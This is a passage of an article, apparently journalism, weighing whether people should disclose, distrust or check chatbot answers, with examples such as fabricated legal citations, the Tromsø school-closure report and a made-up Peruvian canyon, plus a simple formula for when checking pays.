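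A town official raised a good objection with Legge Zero. He used to copy well-written resolutions from other towns, and now he drafts them with ChatGPT and checks them. He asked why he should have to disclose where the text came from if he is responsible for it either way. Legge Zero answered that AI makes it harder to trace what a text is based on, states false details as confidently as true ones, and produces text that looks as though someone has already checked it. This is a fair answer, but it is a better argument for checking than for disclosure, because a "made with AI" label doesn't correct errors.

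### Do people check?

Most users have already received some form of Attivissimo's warning. Google says on Gemini's pages that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should verify its answers. Sortino notes that other chatbots carry similar notices. CNR, Italy's national research council, hosts a guide with the same advice.

The notices have failed with some people. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which someone submitted false citations from AI, and it held 426 cases when Legge Zero wrote about it in autumn 2025. In one, a Californian lawyer cited 23 precedents, 21 of them invented. Many of the professionals admitted they didn't know what a hallucination was. But a database of failures can't show how many lawyers read a warning and checked their citations. To test whether notices help, researchers would have to give two groups the same answers with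 planted errors, show only one group a warning or a set of links, and count the errors each group catches. They should also count the correct answers each group rejects, because a warning could make people doubt everything equally without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Di Raimondo cites a 2025 study by Savoldi and colleagues in which 80.4% of more than 1,500 participants in Italy used generative AI, but their critical understanding of it was limited. Her own questionnaire, for Italian adults who are not specialists, asks people to rate their skills and then gives them true-or-false questions about the technology. She describes their use of chatbots as active but "epistemically fragile", and sees a paradox in people feeling competent to evaluate answers without understanding how chatbots produce them. This could plausibly lead people to trust chatbots too much. But the questionnaire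 relies on people's own accounts of what they do, and they may well check answers less often than they claim.

In February 2025 the Norwegian town of Tromsø justified plans to close schools and nurseries with a 120-page report. Suspicious residents discovered that only seven of its 18 references were real, and journalists then won access to 673 pages of town employees' chats with ChatGPT. According to Legge Zero, most of the text was ChatGPT's, and the employees often contributed no more than "ok" or "good, continue". The project leader had written that no further quality control was necessary. The official in charge resigned, and the town suspended the plan.

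We can't tell from one town how common this is. But the chats show people trusting the chatbot too much in real time, which a survey can't do, and the residents uncovered it just by looking up 18 references.

### The cost of checking

Someone who follows Attivissimo's advice not to trust the results, and so checks every sentence, may lose all the time the chatbot saved. As the models improve, more of that time goes to checks that find nothing.

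Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what an error would cost. Let e be the chance that an answer contains a serious error, L the time lost if nobody notices it, and c the time needed to check. If the check reliably finds the error, it pays when

e × L > c

If a chatbot's answers are wrong 20% of the time, a five-minute check is worthwhile when a mistake would be worse than losing 25 minutes. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold rises to 100 minutes. Many everyday questions fall below that, so checking them wastes time. A mistake in a court filing or a medicine dose is far above the threshold at either rate.

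The advice is harder to apply when checking takes as long as doing the work. A bilingual journalist can check a translation by reading it, and a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. But someone who asks for an overview of an unfamiliar subject can verify it only by doing the reading that the chatbot was supposed to save. Chatbots could help people most with such subjects, but people are also least able to notice mistakes in them. Telling people never to trust the result effectively tells them not to use it, which is too strict when little depends on the answer.

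Attivissimo has not answered this objection directly, but he dealt with a similar problem in another column for the same magazine. In ACSI's *Yuka, l'app-semaforo per cibi e cosmetici aiuta ma va letta bene*, from the first issue of 2023, he discussed Yuka, an app that gives food and cosmetics a coloured rating. He called the weights in its food score (60% nutrition, 30% additives and 10% organic certification) completely arbitrary, but still recommended the app, provided that people know its limits and scroll past the coloured dot to see the details.

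That is better advice than a general "don't trust", and it also applies to chatbots with search, whose users can open the links. But it requires more of those users, because a chatbot may link to a page that doesn't support its answer, while Yuka's details at least explain its own rating.

Users also have to guess how much harm an error could do before they know whether there is one, and even a task that seems harmless, such as planning an outing, can be dangerous. Legge Zero, citing the BBC, reports that two tourists in Peru went looking for the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which AI had invented. They risked ending up at more than 4,000 metres with little oxygen and no phone signal. Checking a map for a minute or calling a local guide could have spared them the trip.
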